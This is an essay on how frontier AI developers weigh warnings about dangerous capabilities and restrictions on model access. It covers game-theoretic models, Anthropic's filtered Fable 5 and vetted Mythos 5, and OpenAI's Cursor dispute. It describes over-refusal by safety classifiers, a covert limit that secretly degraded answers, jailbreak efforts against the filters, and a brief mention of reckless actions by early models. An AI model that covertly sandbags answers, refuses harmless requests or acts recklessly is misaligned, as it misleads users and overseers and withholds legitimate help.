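A warning can lead to pursuit only if q is greater than u. In words, the chance that a developer with a dangerous finding is advanced must exceed the confidence the rival needs before accelerating pays. Otherwise the confirmed danger puts the rival off more than the hint of progress attracts it, and it never accelerates. When q is greater than u,

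probability of pursuit = the smaller of 1 and b / b†,

where b† (read "b dagger") is the value of a warning at which the rival pursues every time:

b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u).

Ding's numbers give b† = 3 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 2 / 0.1 = 6.6, and 4/6.6 is 60.6%.

That percentage depends heavily on the small gap between q and u. If q were 60% instead of 70%, the rival would never pursue. If it were 80%, b† would fall to 4.2 and the rival would pursue after 95% of warnings. Nobody has measured q or u for a real pair of companies, so the example can show the direction of these effects but can't predict how often OpenAI or Google would react.

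### What happens when someone rewards warnings

The value of a warning to the developer, b, has two parts. The first is a lower chance of an accident, which is worth 0.75 to the developer because an accident would hurt it too. The second is an outside reward, such as a subsidy, legal protection or good publicity. In the example so far, this reward is 3.25, so it provides most of the developer's motive to warn.

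Before anyone warns, the chance of an accident is 3.6%. A warning about a real danger lowers the risk by 3 percentage points, and a rival that accelerates in spite of it adds 4. Warnings therefore make the world safer on balance as long as the rival pursues less than 75% of them. Ding's formulas give these results as the reward rises:

| Outside reward | Developers with a finding that warn | Warnings that trigger pursuit | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
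|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 11.4% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 13.1% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 21.2% | 60.6% | −0.024 |
| 4.2 | 26.3% | 75% | 0 |
| 6.25 | 38.3% | 100% | +0.077 |

A higher reward produces more warnings but also makes the rival more likely to pursue the capability after each one. The reward leads more of the advanced developers to warn, which makes a warning a better sign of progress. The rival therefore pursues more often, which deters some of the advanced developers from warning. In the first four rows these effects balance exactly, and advanced developers always give 60% of the warnings. A regulator who checked only whether the published warnings were sound and still came from the same mix of developers would miss the rise in pursuit from 11% to 75%.

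In the model, if the developer gets no reward for warning, its warnings always lower the risk of an accident. The developer has to pay to prepare a warning and may lose ground to its rival, and its only benefit is a smaller chance of an accident that would harm it too. It therefore has no reason to warn if it expects the rival's reaction to add more danger than the defenders remove.

This argument applies to few real announcements, because publicity counts as a reward and a developer seeking investors gets plenty of it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation of Claude Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing", as Ding notes. Altman was not a neutral judge, but Anthropic did stand to gain from looking strong, so its willingness to issue the warning does not prove that doing so made the world safer. The argument also fails if the warning mainly protects the developer's own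 customers while the rival's haste endangers everyone else.

When a warning is worth very little to developers, they may all stay silent, each fearing that the rival would take any warning as proof of an advanced project. Ding dismisses this outcome on technical grounds, arguing that less advanced developers have more to gain from giving a warning, so the rival should assume that an unexpected one came from one of them. It is doubtful that a real rival would reason so carefully about a warning it had never expected.

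The safest reward in the example is 1.725. Some reward helps because the developer ignores the harm an accident would do to others, and so warns too rarely. If a developer already has enough to lose from an accident, any reward would raise the risk.

### Adding a confidential channel

Developers might warn defenders more readily if they could do so without telling rivals. Ding adds this option to the case with a reward of 3.25. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers the accident risk by 2 points instead of 3, but it earns the same reward and the rival never sees it. The confidential report is worth 3.75 to the developer, compared with 4 for a public warning.

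| | Public warnings only | Both channels |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced developers with a finding that report it | 18.2% | 31.3% |
| Other developers with a finding that report it | 28.3% | 32.6% |
| Public warnings that trigger pursuit | 60.6% | 8.3% |
| Fall in accident risk (percentage points) | 0.024 | 0.159 |

An advanced developer now gains an extra 0.25 by going public but loses 3 if the rival accelerates, so it prefers the confidential channel whenever the chance of acceleration is above 0.25/3, or 8.3%. If the rival accelerated more often than that, only developers not worth chasing would warn publicly, and the rival would stop accelerating. The chance that the rival accelerates after a public warning therefore settles at 8.3%.

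About a third of the advanced developers that report use the confidential channel, and all other reports are public. The confidential reports account for only about 0.03 points of the fall in risk. The other 0.13 points come from public warnings, which are now slightly more common and much less likely to prompt rivals to pursue the capability. So most of the channel's benefit comes from giving advanced developers an alternative, even though most of them don't use it.

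A sixfold improvement lowers the accident risk only from 3.6% to about 3.4%. Most developers with a dangerous finding still don't report it, because preparing a report takes more effort than it is worth to them. If all of them reported publicly and the rival never reacted, the risk would fall by 0.6 percentage points.

The result also requires public warnings and confidential reports to earn the same reward. If only public warnings earned the 3.25, a confidential report would be worth 0.5 to the developer. No developer would file one, and pursuit would return to 60.6%. Publicity is a reward that only public warnings earn, so a confidential channel would probably have the least influence on developers that most want to impress investors.

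Ding also assumes that confidential reports stay confidential, but events in late 2026 suggest otherwise. OpenAI and Anthropic had privately told the US government about weaknesses they found in widely used cryptography. According to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*, clues emerged through employees' vague social media posts and through researchers who claimed to have seen findings. If rivals learned of every confidential report, developers would have no reason to choose one over a public warning, which would reach more defenders.

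### Warnings that come with scores, and warnings nobody believes

In Ding's model, the rival has to guess at the developer's progress from its decision to give a warning. Anthropic left much less to guess in April because it published benchmark scores alongside its warning. Ding acknowledges this and leaves such scores out of the model to study the effect of a warning by itself.

If the warnings in this example also included scores showing whether the developer was advanced, the rival would always pursue advanced developers and never the others. Only 8.3% of advanced developers with a finding would then warn, and each of their warnings would raise accident risk by a net 1 point. Less advanced developers could warn without being pursued, and a third of them would. Overall, accident risk would fall by about 0.048 points, twice as much as with public warnings that contain no scores. So publishing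 scores is not necessarily bad for safety, but it makes a warning from a leading developer more dangerous.

The joint statement on the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued on 5 December is closer to the warning in Ding's model. It contains no scores, and the companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Other developers could still learn from it that two companies' unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

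But it differs from the model in two ways. First, the two companies warned together. Each already knew that the other had made similar findings, so neither revealed much to the other by speaking, although competitors elsewhere were also listening. Joint warnings may be an easy way to make leading developers less afraid of pursuit, at least when both have found the same thing. Second, the defence is slow. OpenAI and Anthropic don't expect to finish moving their own systems to safer cryptography until the first half of 2027, so a rival that accelerated in December would have months to make progress before then.

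Ding's model also assumes that the rival believes every warning. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* drops this assumption. Two competing laboratories each have a private warning system, and each must decide whether to share its evidence and whether to fund a costly safety project. Because they are racing, each may suspect the other of exaggerating the danger to slow its rival down. Both then demand so much evidence before acting that even a compelling warning does not lead them to act together. Sharing only the most alarming evidence further reduces trust in whatever the laboratories share. A warning is most credible to a rival that could almost verify the evidence for itself.

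The worst audience for a warning would be a rival that believed in the developer's progress but not in the danger. In Ding's example, this rival would no longer count the extra loss of 3, so it would accelerate if it thought there was even a 30% chance that the developer was advanced. If warnings were worth 4, it would pursue every one. Altman's remark about marketing suggests such a reaction is possible, although it does not show that OpenAI doubted the flaws were real.

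### More rivals, and leads that nobody can close

The developer in Ding's example has one competitor, but frontier developers have several serious ones. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race among several laboratories that share the risk of catastrophe and finds that adding laboratories generally makes each one race harder. If this also holds after a warning, an advanced developer with four competitors has more to fear from giving one than a developer with a single competitor, and Ding's example understates how often such a developer would stay silent.

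Gan also finds a case in which openness slows the race. In an illustrative calculation, three competing laboratories get through the period of fastest AI progress in 18 months, whereas a common rule on how much they devote to research would extend it to 69 months. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, they would slow to that same coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. This is consistent with Ding's model, because Gan's laboratories remove the lead by sharing the findings themselves, while a warning in Ding's model is only a hint that a lead exists.

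If the rival had no hope of catching up, Ding's main result would also reverse, and advanced developers would warn more often than others. Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (2008) analyses a patent contest in which the leader sometimes reveals its results to show its commitment and persuade its rival to quit, even though the rival learns something useful. When development is cheap, the leader can discourage its rival without disclosing anything.

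Drug companies provide some empirical evidence. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, used data on individual clinical trials to study how companies reacted when a competitor disclosed that it had begun an early trial. They invested less in the same field if the competitor was strong and more if it was weak. This fits poorly with Ding's account, in which the rival speeds up because the developer seems to be ahead. But patents or an established product may shut a drug company that comes second out of the market, which is less of a danger in AI. The study is good evidence that disclosure can either discourage or encourage rivals' investment, but weaker evidence about which effect is more common in AI.

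### What data could test the model

Ding's paper is purely theoretical and includes no measurements of real companies. Its central prediction, that advanced developers hide more of their dangerous findings, is hard to check because nobody outside a company can count the warnings it did not give. Ding suggests that an oversight body or an independent evaluator could keep confidential records of all the evaluations developers must run. An analyst could then compare those records with the public warnings to see whether the developers that kept quiet were further ahead.

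A law requiring every developer to publish its dangerous findings could provide another test, because the findings would no longer come disproportionately from less advanced projects. In Ding's example, 70% of the reports would come from advanced developers instead of 60%, and the rival would react to all of them. Rivals should therefore react more strongly to a compulsory report than to a voluntary one with the same content. The comparison would be misleading if developers ran fewer evaluations because of the law, or happened to make a big advance at about the same time.

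Researchers would also have to recognise when a rival is pursuing a capability in response to a warning. A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives vetted users access to its cybersecurity tools. This isn't clear evidence of such a response, because the programme had been running since February and helping defenders is not the same as speeding up research. Ding proposes comparing what a rival does after a warning with its existing training and release schedules, but companies rarely publish those.

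OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is one of the few cases with usable dates. Despite their dispute, OpenAI and Buckmaster agree that OpenAI heard the rumour before it sent its first prompt. But the case tests only half of Ding's theory, because the rumour included nothing about a danger that might have made OpenAI hesitate.

If developers registered dangerous-capability evaluations before running them, as drug companies do with many clinical trials, researchers could look for the selective silence that Ding predicts. Advance registration often lets a researcher tell which trial results are missing. Kao (2025), in *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, compared drug companies before and after a competitor won approval for a drug, to find out how competition affects what they voluntarily disclose from their trials. Collecting enough cases for a similar study of AI developers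 would take years, because they have so far given very few warnings of this kind.

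## Choosing who gets access, and what each choice still reveals

Competitors who can buy access to a model can learn much of what its developer leaves unpublished, so the developer also has to decide who may use it. The table lists eight options, from the widest access to the narrowest. Developers often combine several for a single model.

| Who gets access | What a rival can still measure | What the developer gives up | How the restriction tends to fail |
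|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | Every ability, plus the model's size and running cost | Much of its revenue, and any chance of recalling the model | There is almost nothing left to enforce |
| Anyone, through a public API | Scores, price and speed on any task | Little, apart from the risk of distillation | Rivals collect outputs in bulk |
| Anyone except rivals or certain regions | Nothing directly, but independent testers publish scores | Sales to the barred companies and the tools they own | Barred companies go through resellers, subsidiaries or other people's accounts |
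| Anyone, with some abilities blocked | Every ability left open | Customers who need the blocked abilities, and some whom the filters stop by mistake | Users find ways round the filters |
| Vetted partners | Only what partners and the developer publish | Most revenue, and feedback from ordinary users | Partners talk, share access or turn out to be competitors |
| Governments and evaluators | Scores that the evaluators publish | Nearly all revenue, and customers' endorsements | Findings leak |
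| Staff, with results published | Whether the published results are sound | All sales of the model | The results draw rivals into the same work |
| Staff, in silence | Nothing directly | All sales, and publicity with investors and recruits | Employees talk, and later products show what the model could do |

### Open weights and public APIs

A rival that downloads a model's weights can test the model on any task without the developer knowing. It can run as many attempts as it can afford and measure how much computing power each answer takes. It can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, which exposes abilities the developer meant to block. The weights do not show what the training cost or which experiments failed.

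Open weights also let outsiders recheck old claims. AISLE used mostly open models in its comparison with Mythos Preview, so a sceptic could repeat that part years from now, but repeating Anthropic's side would require access to Mythos Preview. The developer mainly loses revenue by releasing the weights, because any company with enough hardware can sell access to the same model.

A public API gives a rival nearly the same scores, but the developer can see the tests. This became a problem for some testers in June 2026, when Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers on its most capable models for 30 days. Anthropic promised to use the data only for safety, not for training. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation still declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because it did not want to expose its private questions. A competitor with a valuable private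 test set faces the same choice, so the retention rule, though meant for safety monitoring, also discourages some of the most informative tests. Anthropic plans an alternative that may ease the problem by running the monitoring on data stored in the customer's own systems.

### What a contract can forbid

Developers that sell to the public usually forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones. Anthropic treats doing so as a breach of its terms of service. OpenAI accuses xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, now part of SpaceX, of breaking OpenAI's terms. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI also says that xAI's own terms are similar.

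Whether a ban of this kind applies depends on what the customer is doing. A lawyer at a rival company can presumably use Claude to draft a letter, but an engineer there may not use it to build a competing model. Benchmarking falls in between. During Anthropic's dispute with OpenAI in August 2025, Anthropic said it would continue to allow benchmarking, but that was a spokesperson's promise to one company. A developer that depends on testing a rival's model should get written permission that says whether it may use the results to improve its own models.

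Such a ban is also hard to enforce, because a developer sees a customer's requests but not what the customer does with the answers. The evidence OpenAI cites against xAI is Musk's admission under oath, and few other competitors will make such an admission. Anthropic reports finding large-scale attempts to distil Claude in order to train competing models in authoritarian countries, so its terms evidently did not deter everyone.

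Even a perfectly enforced ban would not hide a model's scores from a rival, because a contract binds only the companies that agree to it. Artificial Analysis does not compete with OpenAI or Anthropic, so it can test their models and publish the results. A barred rival can then read the scores, the cost per task and the number of tokens used without sending the model a request.

The rival loses some precision, because published totals don't show which tasks a model solved. In the earlier example with 500 tasks, the rival would need totals from about 930 tasks to measure the gap as precisely as a tester who has the result for each of the 500. Being unable to choose the tasks probably matters more, since no public tester will run the model on the rival's own engineering work.

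A developer could forbid its customers from publishing any test results. But customers use independent scores to choose between models, and many would assume that a developer with such a rule had something to hide.

### OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that offers models from several companies. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide new ones before then, including its forthcoming Astra model.

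OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, given its experience with Musk's companies. It cited xAI's breach and said Twitter had earlier broken its contract with OpenAI, after Musk bought Twitter. OpenAI could cancel its agreement with Cursor only within a limited time after a change of ownership, and it gave the longest notice the contract provided for.

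SpaceX already had a partial substitute for OpenAI's models in Grok 4.5, which its AI division and Cursor had released together in July and which Cursor offered on every plan. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, therefore thought OpenAI had less leverage than it seemed.

On 12 November, OpenAI extended the deadline and left the models in place. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor as Grok Build. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). OpenAI said the agreement strengthened protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both teams had made it possible. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access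 To Its Models* (2026) adds that the deal will bring Astra to more developers and businesses.

The cut-off would have hidden very little about OpenAI's models. Artificial Analysis published scores for GPT-6 Astra in September, while OpenAI was still withholding the model from Cursor, and SpaceX could read them. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own API keys.

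However, the maker of a coding tool that offers several companies' models can see which model's suggestions programmers keep on real code, which public scores don't show. Cursor also has its own benchmark, CursorBench, which Anthropic used in its June system card. SpaceX acquired this source of information when it bought Cursor. But OpenAI said it was worried about breaches of its terms, and the new protections cover outputs, so the dispute seems to have been more about copying than measurement.

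A competitor may buy a customer that was harmless when the developer approved it. In 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's access to its models after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company. A developer that wants to keep rivals out therefore needs the right to cancel access after a change of ownership, as OpenAI had, and must be willing to upset the customer's users by using it.

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

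On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on public sale, and Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners in Project Glasswing. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests. When the classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, Anthropic's apps passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user.

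A competitor could learn most of what Mythos 5 could do by testing Fable 5. Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. The competitor only had to exclude the tasks that triggered a fallback and treat the remaining results as Mythos 5's.

The rate of fallbacks varied by test. Artificial Analysis saw them on about 8% of its tasks, but the rate was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long assignments. The testing firm Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity.

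How refusals were counted could change a score substantially. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 ranked second in Vals AI's ranking with 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 fell to 94th place with 55.6%. If it was about 93% accurate on the questions it answered, it refused roughly two fifths of the total. The same change lowered its score on Vals AI's overall index by only 0.2 points.

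Agents' Last Exam also reports results for the tasks that Fable 5 completed without help. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This comparison is more useful to a competitor, but it leaves out the fields where the classifiers intervene, and Fable 5 could be unusually strong or weak in those.

For the blocked fields, a rival had to rely on the considerable detail that Anthropic published. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8 at tasks such as writing exploits, but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. Experts who tested its knowledge of chemistry found that it made arithmetic errors, lost track of constraints in long sessions and rarely came up with new approaches. A rival would have needed access and a panel of chemists to find these weaknesses itself.

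Anthropic has kept this arrangement for later models. On its page for Claude Mythos 5.2, it describes the model as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 and attributes any gap between their scores to Fable 5.2's safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science the gap is only 0.7 points (75.3% against 74.6%). On CVE Rediscovery, a cybersecurity test, Anthropic gives only the Mythos score, which rose from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1 to 89.6% for Mythos 5.2. So a rival can test most of the model's abilities through Fable 5.2 and use the published Mythos scores to see how fast the restricted abilities are improving.

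The page's comparison on CyScenarioBench, another cybersecurity test, is less reliable. Mythos 5.2 has 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has 61%, but according to a footnote, the two companies' scores come from different tasks. The 15-point gap therefore reveals little about which model is better at hacking.

Anyone who gets past the classifiers can also measure the abilities they block. Before the launch, Anthropic offered rewards for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would defeat the safeguards in general, and nobody found one in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial trial. Anthropic doubts that any developer can prevent such techniques completely, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch.

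Stricter filters are harder to get past, but they also stop more harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after release. Anthropic later improved the biology filters but acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development. It was giving up much of an industry's business, at least until those customers could get vetted access.

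### The hidden limit on AI research

Fable 5 launched with another restriction, which users could not see. It applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answers less useful. Anthropic has since replaced the system card passage describing this restriction, but Willison (2026) preserves the original. That passage mentions three methods: altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs, and applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It said it worried about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards.

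A hidden limit misleads a rival far more than a visible one. When a model refuses, the tester knows to set the question aside, but a weakened answer looks like an ordinary failure. A competitor that tested Fable 5 on its own engineering problems could have underrated the model on the skills that mattered most to their competition. Such a competitor would probably have been among the few organisations affected, so the 0.03% figure is not reassuring here.

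Anthropic disclosed the practice on page 13 of a 319-page document. A careful competitor would have known to distrust a low score on such tasks, but not how much to correct it. The competitor could have looked for a hidden limit by giving the model equally hard problems from ordinary software engineering and comparing the results.

The passage caused an uproar within hours. Goldman (2026) collected the main objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models for his research so underhandedly. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the passage strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier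 research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He thought the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated.

Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, suggested that the limit would hold back people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. He probably overstated its reach, since Anthropic said the limit targeted only the development of frontier language models and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. But nobody outside Anthropic could check this while the limit was invisible. Understanding AI reported that critics also worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model properly.

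Anthropic backed down on the evening of 10 June, the day after the release. It apologised and said that flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as requests about cybersecurity and biology do. The API would also return a reason for each refusal. In an explanation quoted by Willison, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, with very few false positives, which allowed Anthropic to release the model sooner.

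That was a real advantage, and Goldman reports that Anthropic warned of more false positives after making the safeguard visible. Willison welcomed the visible version but would have preferred Anthropic to drop these refusals. Anthropic still withholds Fable 5's help with building a competing model, but a competitor can now see which of its test questions the safeguard affected, and so measure the model more accurately than before.

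### Vetted partners and evaluators

Partner lists tend to grow. Project Glasswing expanded from roughly 50 organisations to about 200 in eight weeks. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes. With every addition, more people learn how good the model is, and some of them will change jobs and may take that knowledge to rival developers.

A developer may also want to give competitors access when they are among the defenders who need the model most. Google, Microsoft and Amazon run much of the software that Project Glasswing is meant to protect, and all three are working with Anthropic on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is.

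Exclusive access does not necessarily bring in more money per user. Anthropic charged the same for Mythos 5 as for Fable 5. A million tokens cost $10 to send and $50 to receive, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview. Partners who use a model mainly for security work also provide little feedback on how it handles spreadsheets or legal documents.

If only governments and independent evaluators have access, even fewer people can talk about the model. Evaluators may see more of it than paying customers do, since Anthropic gives some evaluators versions not trained to refuse harmful requests. METR, for example, tested Mythos 5's ability to do AI research and reached conclusions consistent with Anthropic's own. A competitor can read such conclusions but cannot choose the questions or repeat the test.

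In December 2024, ARC Prize verified the scores of OpenAI's o3 preview, months before OpenAI released the full o3 model. This gave OpenAI independent evidence of a breakthrough without giving its rivals a model to test. But a developer earns nothing from giving evaluators access, and a good score on visual puzzles does not persuade a bank that the model can handle its paperwork. A developer can agree with evaluators on when they will publish, but evaluators who never publish add little to its credibility.

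### Use inside the company

A developer can keep a model for its own staff and publish only the model's results, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their mathematical proofs in autumn 2026. Rivals can be sure that such a proof is sound, but they learn little from it about the model's cost, failures or other skills.

Some developers publish less flattering results too. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, after extensive internal use, did not seem close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. The company also reported seeing no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. A competitor worried about falling behind might find these statements more reassuring than benchmark scores. But it cannot check them, and a developer that wanted its rivals to relax would have reason to make them even if they were false.

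Keeping a model completely secret hides the most, but only while every employee who uses it stays quiet. Journalists had heard about Mythos Preview before its six weeks of internal use were over. Secrecy also makes recruiting harder. The developer can describe the model to a promising candidate in confidence, but a candidate who turns down the job may take that knowledge to a competitor.

### What the developer loses by waiting

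The 12-week half-life from the OpenRouter marketplace gives a rough estimate of the lost revenue. If competitors' newer models arrive on the same dates whether or not the developer has released its own, a version that goes on sale six weeks late loses about 29% of the revenue it would have earned over its life, and one six months late loses about 78%.

These figures are probably too high for most developers, because some customers will buy a company's older models if it holds back its best one. The loss is also smaller if the developer is short of computing capacity, because it can use the same machines to serve other models. Anthropic seems to have been short of capacity in June 2026. It included Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only two weeks at first, and said it would restore the model to them when it had enough capacity.

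A developer that withholds a model also gets no reports from customers who have used it on their own work. Stripe, the payments company, reported that Fable 5 had converted a 50-million-line codebase in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. A prospective customer with a similar codebase will find this report more convincing than a benchmark score.

Public use also exposes mistakes quickly. The question about protein got a normal answer within days. Anthropic's staff had written and approved the hidden limit on AI research, but outsiders persuaded them in about a day and a half that it was a mistake. A small group of partners chosen for their security work might never have raised the problem.

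## Judging why a developer restricted a model

A developer that withholds its best model gives up revenue, feedback and endorsements, so it presumably has a good reason. Outsiders want to know the reason because it helps them predict what the developer will do next. If Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because it lacked computing capacity, a rival should expect a wider release as soon as new data centres open, but if Anthropic feared that hackers would misuse the model, the rival should watch for better safeguards.

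### What Anthropic said and what others suspected

In the system card, Anthropic attributes its decision to restrict the model "largely" to the model's cybersecurity skills, including hacking, so it may have had other reasons too. Anthropic adds in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, did not require the restriction. The decision was therefore at Anthropic's discretion, and outsiders cannot check it against a published threshold.

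Before widening access, Anthropic also needed "cybersecurity (and other) safeguards" to block the most dangerous outputs, which it planned to try out on a less dangerous Opus model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison quotes this plan and calls the delay a reasonable trade-off because the security risks seemed credible.

In FT中文网's *Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity*, a Financial Times column, the security expert Bruce Schneier points to limited computing power, saying that Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand for its coding agent and could not have served everyone who wanted Mythos. He also thought the same warning could have come six months earlier or later. The columnist concludes that outsiders cannot tell how much of the decision was self-interest and how much was caution. That conclusion was fair in April, but more evidence emerged in the following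 months.

David Crawshaw, a software engineer who runs the start-up exe.dev, suspected that Anthropic's real reasons for restricting Mythos were distillation and sales. In a post quoted in AIChief's *Anthropic's Mythos*, he called the safety argument "marketing cover" for the fact that the best models now came only with enterprise agreements and small labs could no longer distil them. He predicted that by the time ordinary users got Mythos, enterprises would have a newer model to themselves.

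Sam Altman complained about fear-based marketing in a conversation with the podcaster Ashlee Vance. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared Anthropic to someone who has built a bomb, is about to drop it on you, and says "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". The comparison is unfair about the money, since Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits, though it charged them for further use. Altman also said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases, although it had just given a similar model to a limited number of customers.

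### What each reason predicts

A developer could have almost any reason for approving only a few users at launch. Its reason is easier to judge from which harmless users it turns away, what it publishes, and what has to change before it lets more people in.

| Main reason | Who is shut out | What the developer still publishes | When access widens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | Anyone it cannot vet, but not trustworthy competitors | Scores and warnings, without details that help attackers | When filters work or defenders have repaired their software |
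| Preventing distillation | Anyone who might collect outputs in bulk | Scores and short samples, but not the model's full reasoning | When the developer can detect and block copying |
| Shortage of computing power | Heavy users who pay little, however harmless | Anything, since publishing uses no capacity | When new computers arrive or the model becomes cheaper to run |
| Selling to large customers | Small customers, however harmless | Endorsements from well-known companies | When a newer model becomes the premium product |
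| Publicity | Nearly everyone, with a loud announcement | The most striking results | When the attention fades, with or without new safeguards |
| Government request | Whoever the government names | Whatever the government allows, perhaps with a complaint | When the government agrees |
| Denying rivals a measurement | Competitors and independent testers, even for small tests | Few scores or none | When rivals can no longer make use of what they would learn |

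A developer may well have several of these reasons at once. In that case, it helps to ask whether the developer would still have restricted the model without a particular one.

### Mythos Preview from April to June

Preventing misuse explains most of what Anthropic did. In April it said it was waiting for safeguards. In June it released Claude Fable 5 with filters against hacking and limited the unfiltered Claude Mythos 5 to vetted users.

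Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies' claims, drew the opposite conclusion from the June release. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he describes a routine of "scare, hype, release" and notes that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the scare. But the release did not give the public the ability that Anthropic had called dangerous. The filters also blocked harmless questions and annoyed paying customers. A company mainly interested in publicity would have had good reason to avoid that.

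Marcus also points out that OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019, and that several people behind that announcement, including Dario Amodei, now work at Anthropic. This history is also consistent with those people having sincerely worried about releases for seven years, so it is weak evidence about whether the motive was publicity or caution.

It is hard to test whether a developer restricted a model for publicity, because a developer that wants to warn defenders has to describe the danger, and a frightening description is also good advertising. The system card includes embarrassing material, such as reckless actions by early versions of the model and problems in Anthropic's own safety procedures. This is weaker evidence against a publicity motive than it would be in an ordinary product launch, since Altman's complaint was that Anthropic was using fear to sell the model. Anthropic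 surely benefited from the attention, but the June filters suggest that it did not restrict the model mainly for that reason.

The rule that partners could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity fits the misuse explanation less well. If Anthropic trusted a bank with the model's most dangerous ability, it could surely have trusted the bank to use the model to summarise contracts. A shortage of computing capacity explains the rule better, because additional uses would have taken up capacity that Anthropic needed elsewhere.

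The price also suggests that limited capacity was a reason for the restriction. When Anthropic still seemed short of capacity, it charged more than twice as much per token for Mythos Preview as it later did for the successors it released in June. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* describes a theory that large new computing deals had made the June release possible.

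The partner programme was probably small compared with a public launch. If partners had spent all $100 million of their credits on output, they would have received 800 billion tokens, less than three times as many as OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem in under a week.

A company that is short of computing power can raise its price or ration use without vetting its customers, so a shortage alone probably doesn't explain why Anthropic restricted access. The June release is stronger evidence of this. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights and the same price, so Anthropic could have given everyone the unfiltered version without needing noticeably more computing power per request, but it still kept that version for vetted users. Most likely, the shortage made it easier for Anthropic to be cautious in April, because it lost little by withholding a model that it could not have served widely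 anyway.

Crawshaw's prediction proved largely wrong. Ordinary customers and enterprise partners got new models on the same day, with the same underlying abilities except those the filters blocked. Anthropic had also given the non-profit Linux Foundation access from the start, which a plan to win enterprise contracts does not explain. Still, the restriction may have helped Anthropic's partners commercially. The Financial Times column notes that a software company that couldn't call its products "Mythos-vetted" would be at a disadvantage against one that could.

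### Why copying needs more access than measuring

Preventing distillation is a more plausible motive than enterprise sales, and it is easy to confuse with preventing benchmarking. Both give a developer reason to keep its model's outputs away from competitors, but a competitor needs far more outputs to distill a model than to benchmark it.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that a copy's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier can obtain and how much computing power is available to train it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that the copier can target particular skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many. Copying a single skill presumably takes far fewer outputs than copying a whole model.

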